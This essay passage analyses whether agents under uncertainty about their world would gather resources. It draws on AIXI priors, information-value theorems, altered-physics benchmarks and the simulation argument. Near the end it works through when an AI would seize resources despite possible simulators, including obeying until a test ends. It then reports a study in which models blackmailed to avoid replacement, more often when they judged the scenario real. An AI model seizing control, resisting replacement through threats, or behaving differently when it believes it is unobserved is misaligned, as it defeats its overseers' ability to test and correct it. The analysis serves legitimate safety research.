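The case with even odds resembles the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems concern methods of searching a finite set for its best member. If every possible assignment of scores to the members counts equally, any two methods that never check the same member twice do equally well on average.

Neither result makes resources worthless. Each key is worth 5/8 at even odds, and an agent without a key can't enter any room. To cancel even the advantage of having a key, the agent would have to give enough probability to worlds where keys do harm, such as one where every door is open except to people carrying a key.

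### Which prior to use

Defenders of the broader view can reply that no sensible agent would consider the swapped world equally likely. If key A has opened the north wing every day for a year, that is evidence that it will do so tomorrow.

The same year of evidence also fits a world where the locks swap tonight. An agent can appeal to simplicity to explain why that world is less likely, since the swap makes its description longer. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, makes this precise by treating possible worlds as computer programs and halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If the swap adds ten bits, that world's program starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of the program for the world where the locks stay the same. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, chooses its actions using a prior of this kind. According to *One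 Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI learns by eliminating programs that conflict with what it has observed.

The length of a program, however, depends on the machine that runs it. This matters little for prediction, because one universal machine can imitate another with a fixed translation program, so changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI. A forecaster sees what happened even when its forecast was wrong, but an agent never sees what would have followed from the actions it didn't take.

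Leike and Hutter demonstrated this with what they call a dogmatic prior, a universal prior that can keep AIXI following any policy that a computer could carry out. If the policy is never to store energy, for example, the prior gives a very high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent obeys but gives it zero reward forever once it disobeys. As long as the agent obeys, it observes exactly what it would in a world without the punishment, so experience never lowers that probability.

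The size of the effect depends on a number ε, which can be arbitrarily small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1, the agent believes with a probability of about 91 percent that it will be punished for disobeying, so it expects a reward of at most about 0.09 from storing energy. As long as it expects more than 0.1 from carrying on as before, it will never try storing energy. A different prior could make another agent hoard just as persistently.

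Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, for agents that care about only a fixed number of steps. Every program on their machine begins with a string of bits, one for each step, and the machine uses the string to scramble the agent's actions before it runs the rest of the program. All the strings have equal weight, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does, and no resource has any value to it. This is like giving the two keys even odds, but for every action at once.

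Both priors are contrived. Every program on the machine behind the indifference prior is longer than the agent's lifetime, and the construction fails if the lifetime grows but the machine stays the same. Leike and Hutter call that machine unnatural. But it is hard to say what would make a machine natural, and they wrote in 2015 that no answer was in sight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers allowing only machines that a short program can simulate on some reference machine, but points out that someone would then have to choose the reference machine.

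An agent can also escape some bad priors by experimenting, and Leike and Hutter suggest adding an extra incentive to explore. An agent that has safely stored energy can rule out a world that punishes all storage. But past use is evidence mainly about the kinds of use the agent has tried. If it has safely stored ten units a thousand times, it could still be in a world that punishes anyone who stores a million, and it can dismiss that world only by relying on its prior. This limit matters for the agents that Omohundro and Bostrom describe, because they would gather far more than anyone has before.

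## The view that knowledge and adaptability outlast particular goods

An agent that thinks both arrangements of the locks are equally likely has no reason to prefer key A to key B, but it does have a reason to want a map showing which lock is where. On the third view, an agent that doesn't know what kind of world it is in should likewise focus less on stocking up on any one good and more on finding things out and staying able to change its plans.

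### Three notions of power

Levinstein and Rushing think the debate about AI and power conflates three notions. The first, resource control power, is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's work. Presidents and heads of large companies have a lot of it. Control of one of Jupiter's moons wouldn't count, even if some agent badly wanted it, because humanity's fate doesn't depend on that moon. The second, goal robust power, is the ability to reach a fixed goal however circumstances change, like that of a traveller who can pay for a taxi if her bus breaks down. An agent has the third, goal agnostic power, if an observer who doesn't know its goal would still expect the agent to achieve it.

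Levinstein and Rushing expect capable agents to seek goal-robust power. They think these agents will converge on plans that survive surprises, and "not necessarily particular things in the world like money or social influence". The taxi money gives the traveller power only because it lets her change her plan, so a friend with a car would do just as well. She can also gain some of this power without owning anything extra. Levinstein and Rushing point out that if she sets out by train she can still switch to a taxi, but if she starts in a taxi she can no longer take the train.

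A good's usefulness depends on the agent's goal and on what else the agent can do. Money is of little use to someone who wants to become a monk, and a car gets a commuter to work on time only if she can drive. Levinstein and Rushing also imagine an AI system that wants to calculate the digits of π. It might turn everything within reach into computers, or it might find it safer to seed the galaxy with hardy microbes engineered to do the calculation, which could survive rival AI systems and cosmic accidents. Levinstein and Rushing acknowledge that some agents will instead choose a fragile plan if it offers a small chance of extreme success.

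Unsurprisingly, agents prefer plans that work in more circumstances, but that claim predicts little until someone specifies what the plans contain. Levinstein and Rushing largely accept this, concluding that people who don't know an AI system's goal should be agnostic about whether it would seize resources. Their examples also involve particular goods, since the microbes need matter and energy and the taxi driver wants to be paid. Unless there is some reason to think that knowledge carries over between worlds better than money does, the third view is only a warning against guessing.

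### Why free information doesn't hurt

The statistician I. J. Good supplied part of that reason in 1967, with a theorem that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proved in a note that stayed unpublished until 1990. It compares an agent that acts now with one that first looks at some free evidence. Let U(a, w) be the utility of action a in world w, and let e be what the agent might observe. The two agents can expect:

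- acting now: max over a of Σ p(w) · U(a, w)
- looking first: Σ p(e) · [max over a of Σ p(w | e) · U(a, w)]

The expected value of choosing after looking is never lower than that of choosing without looking. Suppose action a is the best choice without looking. The agent could look and then do a whatever it saw. Its probabilities after looking, averaged over everything it might see, equal its probabilities before, so this policy has the same expected value as doing a without looking. If there is some chance of seeing something that would make another action better than a, looking first has a higher expected value.

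In the two-key building, an agent that hasn't yet seen the rooms can always use a map to reach the larger wing, which is worth 3/4. Without the map, the agent could expect 5/8 at even odds, so the map is worth 1/8. If the original world has a probability of 0.8, the agent could expect 0.70 by taking key A, so the map is worth 0.05. Agents that already know which room they want gain more from the map, because they can use it to reach the smaller wing if their room is there. Their average gain is 0.175 at even odds and 0.07 when the original world has a probability of 0.8.

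If the odds are even, every agent gains from the map unless it values the two wings equally. The map is therefore a better candidate than either key for a resource that very different agents would gather.

The theorem holds only if the agent updates its probabilities in the standard way and then chooses the best action by the same utility function. Looking must not use up anything the agent values, and it must not change which world the agent is in or which actions it can take. Even then, the guarantee covers only what the agent expects by its own prior, so a map that is usually right will still sometimes send it to the wrong place.

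The mathematician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that if someone can imitate one source of information by adding noise to another, the second source is at least as good for every agent, whatever its goal and prior, and that if no one can, some agent will prefer the first. For example, suppose one map is right 90 percent of the time and another 70 percent. Anyone with the better map can imitate the worse one by randomly reversing what it shows one time in four.

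This guarantee is stronger than any available for the keys, since it holds for unknown beliefs as well as unknown goals. But it establishes only which map is better, and the rate at which an agent should trade one for the other still depends on its prior. At even odds, the better map is worth 0.10 to an agent that hasn't seen the rooms, and the worse one 0.05. At 0.8, the better map is worth 0.025 and the worse one nothing, because the agent would take key A whatever the worse map showed. Many sources can't be ranked at all. If there are three possible worlds, one test might identify the first and another the third, and agents will disagree about which test they prefer.

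Information also has to arrive while the agent can still act on it. If the agent gets a map after choosing its key, the map is useful only if the agent can exchange the key. The right to exchange, in turn, doesn't help an agent that has learned nothing since it chose. The third view therefore combines knowledge and adaptability.

### When an agent would rather not know

The simplest exception arises when an agent must give something up to get information. At 0.8, it shouldn't give up more than 0.05 for a perfect map. Getting information can also be risky. Good's theorem doesn't imply that Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent should find out whether storing energy is really punished, because the only test is to store some and risk the punishment.

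Other people may also react to what an agent knows. Suppose a flood will destroy one of two farmers' harvests, and each farmer is equally likely to be hit. A harvest is worth 100, and each farmer's utility is the square root of what he ends up with. If they agree to share the surviving harvest, each gets 50, for a utility of about 7.1. If a forecast first tells them both whose harvest will be destroyed, the lucky one has no reason to share, and each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is only 5. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described losses of this kind in 1971. A farmer who saw the forecast in secret could profit from it, but if his neighbour knew he had seen it, the neighbour would be wise to refuse any deal he proposed.

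The last exception matters most for an agent that is unsure what kind of world it is in. Good assumed that the agent has a precise probability for everything. Suppose an agent can bet on a fair coin, winning 6 on heads and losing 4 on tails, for an average gain of 1. It also has no idea how likely it is that its world is a simulation, so it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as permissible. Someone who knows both answers offers to tell it, for free, whether "the coin landed heads" and "this is a simulation" have the same truth value.

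If the agent hears that the two statements match, its probability of heads becomes its probability of a simulation, which could be anything. If it hears that they differ, its probability of heads becomes one minus the probability of a simulation. An agent that judges a bet by the worst probability it allows will then turn this bet down. Knowing this in advance, it would pay up to 1 not to be told. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discussed such cases in 2008. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele later defended imprecise probabilities despite these cases, but preferred decision rules that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over rules that require it to.

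### Which knowledge survives a change of rules

Good and Blackwell take for granted that the agent can interpret what it sees. That ability depends on what the agent already knows, and some of that knowledge may not hold in a different world. A ship's navigator knows where the reefs are near her home port and that the tides follow the moon. She also knows how to measure water depth with a weighted line, and she knows trigonometry.

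A sailor's knowledge of her local reefs is useless in another ocean, but the tides there still follow the moon. In a world where tides followed some other rule, her tide tables would be dangerous, because following them would take her over rocks at the wrong hour. She could still measure the depth with a sounding line, and after a few weeks she could draw up new tables. A method of inquiry can thus be used to replace both local facts that fail in a new place and laws of nature that fail under new rules.

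Trigonometry would remain true in any world, but it might not remain useful. The theorems about flat triangles give wrong distances over long voyages on Earth, so navigators use a different set for spheres. Someone in a new world would have to take measurements to find out which theorems applied. They would also need a brain or a sheet of paper that kept their figures intact while they worked, and that world's rules would determine whether they had one.

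Methods of inquiry can fail too. Measuring the depth ahead with a line helps a navigator only if the depth will be much the same when the ship gets there. If the depth at each moment were a fresh random draw, she couldn't use even a thousand measurements to predict the next one. Nobody else could predict it either, so she would lose only the time she spent measuring.

In some worlds, her method could do worse than guessing. For any computer program that forecasts whether the next digit in a sequence will be 0 or 1, we can build a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the forecast. The program is wrong every time, while someone tossing a coin would be right about half the time. The sequence isn't random, since a second program could predict it perfectly by running the first and reversing its forecasts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a construction like this in 1963 to argue against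 hopes for a single formal method of induction. No forecasting program therefore works in every world, but some work in far more worlds than a list of reefs does.

### Old knowledge in altered games

Researchers have tested some of this by changing the rules or appearance of games. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small game in which a figure must fetch a key and reach a door without touching spikes or enemies. They also built other versions, most of which looked different but kept the same layout and shortest route. They asked 120 people per version to finish quickly, without telling them the goal.

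Players finished the original game in 1.8 minutes on average. When plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures of objects, they took 4.3 minutes. When the pictures were misleading, with enemies drawn as coins and a ladder drawn as fire, they took 6.1 minutes, so false expectations slowed them more than having none. With every visual clue hidden, they averaged 20 minutes and 40 deaths. Changes to the physics or controls slowed players less. They needed about 3 minutes when Dubey and colleagues either turned the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversed the arrow keys. Both versions kept the original pictures, so players could still recognize the objects.

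In another game, a robot stood near a princess, and rewards were hidden in the empty space around them. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players' assumption was reasonable, since the princess is the goal in most games of this sort, but they didn't search the empty space because they didn't expect to find anything there.

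Language models know far more physics than the average game player, but that knowledge can hinder them when the rules change. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described invented worlds to three models in everyday language. In one world, force equals mass times velocity, so an object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. The models had to infer the rules from 10 to 12 observations, state them precisely and make numerical predictions. They passed 6 of 15 trials in that world and none of 15 in a harder one with four altered domains. In the harder world, they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often got the amount wrong because they used ratios from ordinary physics. When Zhang asked them to check their work, they reported no mistake in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one.

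In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) paired real scientific laws with altered versions and asked nine models to find each formula from four measurements. The models recovered the exact formula in 18 to 67 percent of attempts for classic laws from the history of science, but never for the altered versions of those laws. Zhao and colleagues suggest that knowing the real laws may keep models from accepting the altered ones. The comparison can't settle this, because some alterations add terms or interactions that might make the formula harder to find even for someone who had never studied physics.

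The exact formula is also a high standard for an agent that only needs to predict what will happen next. A navigator can use a tide table that is accurate to a few centimetres without knowing why the tides follow it. With eight measurements, the three models that Zhao and colleagues tested at different budgets made accurate predictions on altered laws from recent papers in 47 to 65 percent of attempts.

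### Learning the new rules

Knowing a world's rules can be very valuable. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 text games, each with its own hidden rules and hidden goal. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the games. Given a short description of each game's rules, but no advice on strategy, it won 69. It also almost stopped using the practice area where players can experiment, because it had little left to find out.

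A description of the rules helps only a player who can use it. *Witness* (2026) reports a similar test on eight puzzle games, in which providing the rules raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 by 34.1 points to 97.8, but a second model still had substantial difficulty. The description is also specific to its game. A rule about lilies in one game won't help in the next, but a player can take along the skill of finding such rules.

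AI systems have recently become much better at this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of games played on a coloured grid without stated rules or goals. Players are scored on how few actions they need compared with people. Human testers could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9 percent with a second one. With the second harness and maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels. It made up a shorthand for each game and used it to list objects, coordinates and rules in its notes.

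Models do worse when the possibilities haven't been narrowed down for them. Zhao and colleagues also gave models a formula containing both the real and the altered law, so they only had to find out which applied. GPT-6 Astra identified the right one after a single experiment more than 95 percent of the time. This resembles the two-key building, where the agent knows both possible arrangements. Without the two candidates, Astra found the exact altered law in 16.7 percent of attempts for recent papers and 1.7 percent for classic laws, even though it could choose its own experiments. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) warned eleven models that the laws of a simulated universe might differ from ours and let them experiment. The strongest passed in about half of the 22 universes and consistently failed where something was hidden, such as invisible particles or an extra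 dimension.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put twelve models in a simulated room of balls and boxes where one physical law was different, and invited them to explore without mentioning that there was anything to discover. Astra identified the law and backed it up with experiments in 16.7 percent of runs, and the other eleven models never did. In one room, pushing any object would briefly stop a force that was driving a red ball north. When the ball started moving again by itself, Astra dropped the collision test it had planned and investigated. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan.

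Astra's success rate rose to 28.6 percent when Yang and colleagues told it to look for altered laws and gave it a clue. Good's theorem assumes that an agent already has a list of the worlds it might be in, but a model in these rooms first had to consider that its list might be incomplete.

### What adapting requires

The gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores comes largely from memory. On the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The second harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain from the same two features with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with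 Sol's 7.8, although Sol got its score on the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 on that same harness, which is still a large improvement.

With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the second harness, 34 points higher than on the standard one at maximum effort. In these games, at least, keeping its earlier reasoning mattered more than doing extra reasoning at each step. That memory is stored on someone's computer, so an agent that lost the computer would also lose much of its ability to adapt.

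Equipment mattered in Yang and colleagues' rooms, where models could build devices such as pendulums and weighing platforms. When the researchers removed this option, Astra's success rate fell from 16.7 to 4.8 percent. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 made no difference, because Astra stopped after about 40 either way.

These results count against the idea that an agent can choose adaptability instead of goods. Learning how a world works takes memory, instruments and time, and each of these depends on how that world works. The results do support the narrower claim that goods used for learning keep their value across more worlds than goods used for one purpose. This is still an inference, because none of the experiments let players carry money or materials from one game to the next, which would have allowed a comparison with what they had learned.

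### Worlds made to be solved

People designed all of these worlds so that somebody could work them out. ARC Prize tested each ARC-AGI-3 game on members of the public and kept the ones that people could solve. It also let the games rely on only a few basic assumptions, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. At least one person beat every game in DiG-bench on a first attempt. Zhao and colleagues' simulators have no measurement error, and the law never changes during a run. ARC Prize says its games, with their fixed mechanics and goals, don't represent the complexity of the real world.

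The altered worlds are mostly ordinary, with one or two unusual features. Repeating an experiment still gives a consistent result, notes stay as the player wrote them, and arithmetic still applies. A player who does well shows that a method of inquiry can make up for lost knowledge of the rules in worlds where inquiry works. The experiments can't show how often such a method would work, because the testers would have rejected a world like Putnam's sequence.

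The games also let players start again after a fatal mistake. In Dubey and colleagues' hardest version, players died about once every thirty seconds, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. With only one life, most of them would have died before learning anything.

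## The view that only worlds where resources work should guide the choice

An agent with one life can't rule out every strange world by experiment before it has to act. The fourth view holds that it doesn't need to, because it loses little by gathering resources in a world where they are useless. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik, 2016) quotes a version of this argument from Michael Vassar, a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Vassar argues that someone who thinks he is Napoleon, and knows that everyone who thinks so is in a mental institution, should still act like Napoleon "because if you are, your actions matter a lot".

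### The simulation argument

The view matters most for simulated worlds, because there is a serious argument that we live in one. Bostrom argued in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) that at least one of three claims is true: civilizations like ours almost always die out before they can simulate their own history in detail, civilizations that can run such simulations almost never run many of them, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

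To see why, suppose the first two claims are false, so that some civilizations survive and run many simulations of their past. Greene conservatively estimates in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that a computer could simulate all of human history a million times every second. People in simulations would then vastly outnumber people outside them, and nobody could tell which group they belonged to. The third claim follows if a computer running the right program would be conscious, as a brain is, and if people who can't tell which group they are in should judge the odds by the sizes of the groups.

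A common objection is that if we live in a simulation, everything we know about computers comes from inside it and may not be true outside. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, replies that if we don't live in a simulation, we can take the evidence about computers at face value, and the argument holds. If we do, the argument's third claim, that we live in a simulation, is true anyway.

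The argument doesn't establish which of the three claims is true, and philosophers disagree about how likely the third is. Bostrom gives it a "substantial probability" but prefers not to name a number. He advises dividing one's confidence among the three claims, which Greene takes to imply a probability of about one in three. Chalmers puts it at 25 percent or more.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues for a much higher probability that we live in a simulation. Harris's *Summary*, a short account of Thomas's paper, explains that Thomas asks how many simulated people we should expect for each unsimulated one if we are unsimulated. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that our descendants will simulate a million people for each real one. The expected ratio is then at least 10,000 to 1, and Thomas proves that the odds that we live in a simulation are at least that high. Given the same 1 percent,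 Bostrom's argument would support a probability of only about 1 percent. Thomas's result depends on which worlds count as similar to ours. Our universe seems to have been mostly lifeless for billions of years, and few simulators would run all that time when they could just make a world look old.

### When a world drops out of the choice

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to living in a simulation. A resource would be worth 100 to it in base reality and nothing in a simulation, and the agent would have to give up 1 to get the resource in either case. The expected gain is 0.1 × 100 − 1, or 9, so the agent should get the resource even though it will probably be useless.

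Suppose having the resource also does 20 units of damage in the simulation, perhaps because the simulators punish hoarding. The expected gain becomes 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 − 1, or −9. Without that damage, the expected gain is 9, so the agent should instead choose an alternative that yields 15 in both worlds if it has one. The table adds two cases in which the alternative yields 15 in only one world. The last column gives the probability of a simulation below which the agent should choose the resource.

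| Case | Value of the resource | Value of the alternative | Choose the resource below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource useless in the simulation | 9 | 0 | 99% |
| Resource does 20 units of damage there | −9 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Alternative pays 15 in both worlds | 9 | 15 | 84% |
| Alternative pays 15 in base reality only | 9 | 1.5 | 98.8% |
| Alternative pays 15 in the simulation only | 9 | 13.5 | 86.1% |

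The fourth row hardly differs from the first, because the alternative is useless in the simulation too. A world can be ignored only when all the agent's options do equally well there, not whenever one resource is useless. The saver who wants to protect a distant forest could spend the money on trees in her own street instead. A simulation that contains the street but not the forest still counts in favour of the street trees.

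Defenders of the fourth view are therefore right that the uselessness of resources in some worlds changes little by itself. An agent that is 98 percent sure its money is worthless should still pay 1 for the chance of gaining 100. But they must also assume that nothing else the agent might do would make it better or worse off in worlds where the usual resources fail. That depends on the rules of each world, and an agent that knows little about those worlds may be unable to check.

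### Adding worlds where a resource does nothing

The same reasoning applies to agents with unknown goals. Tarsney has two ways of ranking positions by the lotteries they offer, inclusion and interiority. Both rankings still hold when we add worlds where the resource does nothing, as long as the agent learns which world it is in before using the resource.

Suppose the resource works in world A, which has probability q. There the agent can choose from a set of lotteries S if it has the resource and from a smaller set T if it doesn't. In world B the resource does nothing, so the agent chooses from the same set U either way. An agent that will learn which world it is in can plan to take lottery a in world A and lottery b in world B. Its overall lottery is:

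q · a + (1 − q) · b

In the first case, inclusion, every lottery in T is also in S, so the agent can still get every overall lottery it could have had without the resource. It can also get a new one. By Tarsney's proof, some utility function ranks a lottery in S above everything in T. An agent with that utility function does better in A with the resource and equally well in B, so its best overall lottery must be one it couldn't have had without the resource.

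Interiority requires each lottery in T to have some room around it inside S, so that the agent can shift a little probability in any direction. If that room has size ε, the corresponding room in the mixture of worlds is at least q · ε. It shrinks as world A becomes less likely, but it stays above zero as long as q does. Agents with random goals will therefore still choose a free resource that has a one-in-a-million chance of working, though they will give up less to get it than they would for a more reliable one.

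If the agent doesn't learn which world it is in, the result can fail. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in world A or world B and has time for one action. There are three possible outcomes, each with a one-third chance if the agent does nothing useful. In world A, the agent can spend its purse to raise the chance of any one outcome to 40 percent. In world B, the purse does nothing, but pressing one of three buttons makes an outcome certain. The buttons do nothing in world A.

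An agent that knows which world it is in would spend the purse in A and press a button in B. This gives its favourite outcome a 70 percent chance, compared with about 67 percent without the purse. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can press a button for a 67 percent chance or spend the purse for a 37 percent chance. It presses the button, so the purse adds nothing to its power.

Simulations may often be like this second case. Bostrom thinks advanced simulators could easily keep people from finding out that they are in a simulation, for example by editing the memories of anyone who noticed something odd. The agent would then have to decide how to use its resources without knowing whether it was in a simulation.

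### Short simulations and repeated acts

Tomasik considers an alternative that does some good in both kinds of world. He writes for people who want to reduce suffering, and who can either help beings alive now or try to influence what civilization does over billions of years. The second plan resembles the hoarding that Omohundro and Bostrom predict, since most of the benefit comes late. Simulators can run many short simulations with the computing power needed for one long one, so most simulations probably end early. Long-term plans would then succeed only in base reality, while near-term help would do some good in simulations too.

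A person may also have many copies in different simulations, all of whom make the same choice she does. If she helps someone today, so do all her copies. Tomasik estimates how much difference this makes.

Let E be the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two, and N the amount that an average civilization's computers will produce later. F is the fraction of N that consists of detailed simulations of planets about to colonize space, such as ours might be. With some simplifying assumptions, each E of real early history goes with N · F of simulated early history, so the probability of being in base reality is:

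P = E / (E + N · F)

Near-term help can affect E. Long-term plans can affect N, but only in base reality. Tomasik multiplies their value by T, because future experiences may be more intense and easier to influence, and by D, because plans for the distant future are less likely to work. The value of long-term plans relative to near-term help is then:

L/S = P · N · T · D / E = T · D / (E/N + F)

If there are no simulations, F is zero and the ratio grows without limit as the future gets larger, but otherwise it can never exceed T · D / F, because a larger future also contains more simulations of the past. This limits how much the potential gains from a large future can strengthen the case for an agent gathering resources now.

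Tomasik sets T at 10,000, D at one in a thousand and F at one in a million, which makes long-term plans about ten million times as valuable as near-term help. He suggests that E/N may be below 10⁻³⁰. If it were 10⁻³⁰, long-term plans would be 10³¹ times as valuable as near-term help without simulations, so simulations reduce the ratio by a factor of 10²⁴. The probability of being in base reality would be about 10⁻²⁴, but acting like Napoleon would still be the better plan.

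Tomasik makes clear that these inputs are little better than guesses. He gets D by combining two discounts. The first reflects lower confidence that an action will help in the far future (perhaps 53 percent, compared with 75 percent for a near-term action), and the second reflects the possibility that later generations may undo what it achieves. T could be 10,000 if just 0.01 percent of future experience were a hundred million times as intense as ours. F could be close to 1 or below 10⁻¹⁵. If F were 0.01 and T were 1, near-term help would be ten times as valuable as long-term plans.

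Tomasik also considers a defence of long-term plans much like the fourth view. The argument is that simulations may not exist, so there is a fair chance that we are in base reality, and the stakes are astronomical only there. Suppose an agent assigns a 1 percent probability to there being no simulations. If it thinks of itself as one individual, long-term plans are then about 10²⁹ times as valuable as near-term ones, using Tomasik's other figures. If it thinks of itself as all its copies at once, as he recommends, the ratio stays near ten million, because in the other 99 percent of cases its copies repeat every near-term act so often that near-term stakes are astronomical too.

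The right answer therefore depends on how an agent should think about its copies and on its goal. An agent that wants paperclips wherever they are can count those its copies make in simulations. If it cares only about paperclips in base reality, the simulated ones give it no reason to prefer near-term acts. Tomasik mentions people who think that duplicates of an experience add little value, and they would also discount the repeated acts.

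Few people draw practical conclusions as strong as these figures might suggest. The economist Robin Hanson advised that people who may be in a simulation should care less about the future and live more for today. Bostrom thinks Hanson's reasons are weak and that other considerations partly offset them. He says that, to a first approximation, people should do what they would do anyway, such as brush their teeth and be kind to others.

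### The risk of termination

If simulators might end a world because of what somebody does in it, that is a penalty like the one in the second row of the table, possibly a far larger one. Greene argues that running simulations of one's own ancestors carries this risk. The computer in base reality has to run every simulation inside a simulation. If simulated people could start their own without limit, the work would multiply until the computer could do nothing else. Programmers today usually stop a runaway program. Simulators could instead change the laws of physics or people's desires so that nobody built such computers, but that would spoil a simulation meant for studying how history might have gone.

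Greene imagines a computer scientist, Margaret, who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life. To prevent endless nesting, the program terminates any simulated Margaret who decides to run it. She assigns a value of 1 to running the program in base reality, −1 to being terminated and 0 to not running it.

If all the Margarets reason alike, either all of them run the program or none do. If they run it, nearly all of them are in simulations, so each should expect a value close to −1. If the original Margaret doesn't run it, there are no simulations and nobody is terminated. Greene concludes that she shouldn't run the program, but some decision theorists, who count only what an act causes, think the case has no stable answer. On their approach, Margaret should run the program while she thinks she is probably in base reality, but as she becomes more inclined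 to run it, she gets more evidence that she is in a simulation.

The sums in the table and the derivation about lotteries assume that the probability of being in a simulation is the same whatever the agent chooses. For Margaret, that probability depends on her choice, because the choice is evidence about which world she is in. She can't ignore the simulated worlds, because deciding to ignore them would make it likely that she was in one.

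Greene thinks most other uses of computing power are less risky, because the work they require is bounded and simulators could plan for it. Bostrom suggests that simulators might step in whenever a civilization used too much computing power. Even a small risk could matter if the loss were big enough. In the first row of the table, a one-in-a-thousand chance of termination in the simulation would cancel the whole expected gain if the agent lost 10,000 by being terminated. Greene compares this with the safety review of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. He argues that if reviewers had found even a 0.001 percent chance that it would destroy everything, only extreme benefits could have justified switching it on.

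Greene has also heard the objection that his argument is a version of Pascal's Wager, which recommends belief in God because the reward would be infinite. He replies that his stakes are finite and that the possibility he describes is specific enough for people to judge its likelihood. His evidence that simulators would terminate a world comes mainly from how people use computers now, which may be a poor guide to beings with unknown motives. Simulators might even reward the people in a terminated simulation. Greene takes this possibility seriously but sees no evidence for it that would justify running the risk.

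He gives a similar warning about physics experiments that test whether we live in a simulation, such as searches for unusual patterns in high-energy cosmic rays. He compares them to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. We would learn little from an ordinary result, since a good simulation would produce it too. A clear sign of a simulation could change history so much that the simulation was no longer useful for research, and the simulators might stop it. Bostrom agrees that we probably shouldn't run such a test. Good's theorem doesn't support running one, because it covers only cases where looking doesn't change what happens to the observer.

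### Deferring to possible simulators

Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that an AI system might restrain itself because it suspected it was in a simulation. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, calls this "anthropic capture" and describes it as a method of control in which the AI tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward.

Whether this would work depends on what the AI wants. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it is in a simulation whose owners reward obedience and prevent any attempt to seize resources. In base reality, it would get what it wants only by seizing resources. If it wants a single paperclip, which the simulators would give it, obedience has a 90 percent chance of success and seizure has a 10 percent chance, so it should obey.

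An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible faces a different choice. The simulators might give it a million, while in base reality it could perhaps make 10³⁰. If it is 90% confident that it is in a simulation, it should expect 900,000 paperclips from obeying and 10²⁹ from seizing control. Unless it thinks the simulators would reward it on a similar scale, it should act as if it were in base reality. The method therefore suits goals that limited resources can satisfy, and fails for goals that more resources would always advance.

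The possibility of being in a simulation could restrain even Bostrom's paperclip counter, the agent that uses spare resources to recheck its 32 paperclips. Suppose obeying gives the agent a 99 percent chance of success whether or not it is in a simulation, while seizing resources gives it a 99.9 percent chance in base reality and no chance in a simulation. The agent should obey if it thinks there is more than about a 0.9 percent chance that it is in a simulation.

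The simulators' wishes are harder to guess than this suggests. They might be studying how AI systems take over planets and have no interest in one that obeys. The agent that wants one paperclip might divide its 90 percent equally between simulators who reward obedience and simulators who reward seizure. If so, obedience succeeds with a probability of 0.45 and seizure with a probability of 0.55. The two kinds of simulation cancel out, so the agent's choice depends on what works in base reality.

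A capable AI might also become confident that it is in base reality, and then it would have no simulators to fear. Its builders would find it hard to keep it in doubt, since they don't have the abilities that Bostrom attributes to advanced simulators. And an AI that expected a simulated trial to end at some point might obey until then and seize resources afterwards.

### Models that think they are being tested

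Language models already meet artificial situations in safety tests, and sometimes remark on it. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which models acted as agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learned that it was about to be replaced and could try to prevent this by threatening to reveal an affair. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate of the models listed, at 79 percent.

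The researchers also asked Claude whether it thought the scenario was real. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes one of them, Aengus Lynch, as reporting that Claude blackmailed 55 percent of the time when it concluded that the scenario was real and 6.5 percent when it concluded that the scenario was an evaluation.

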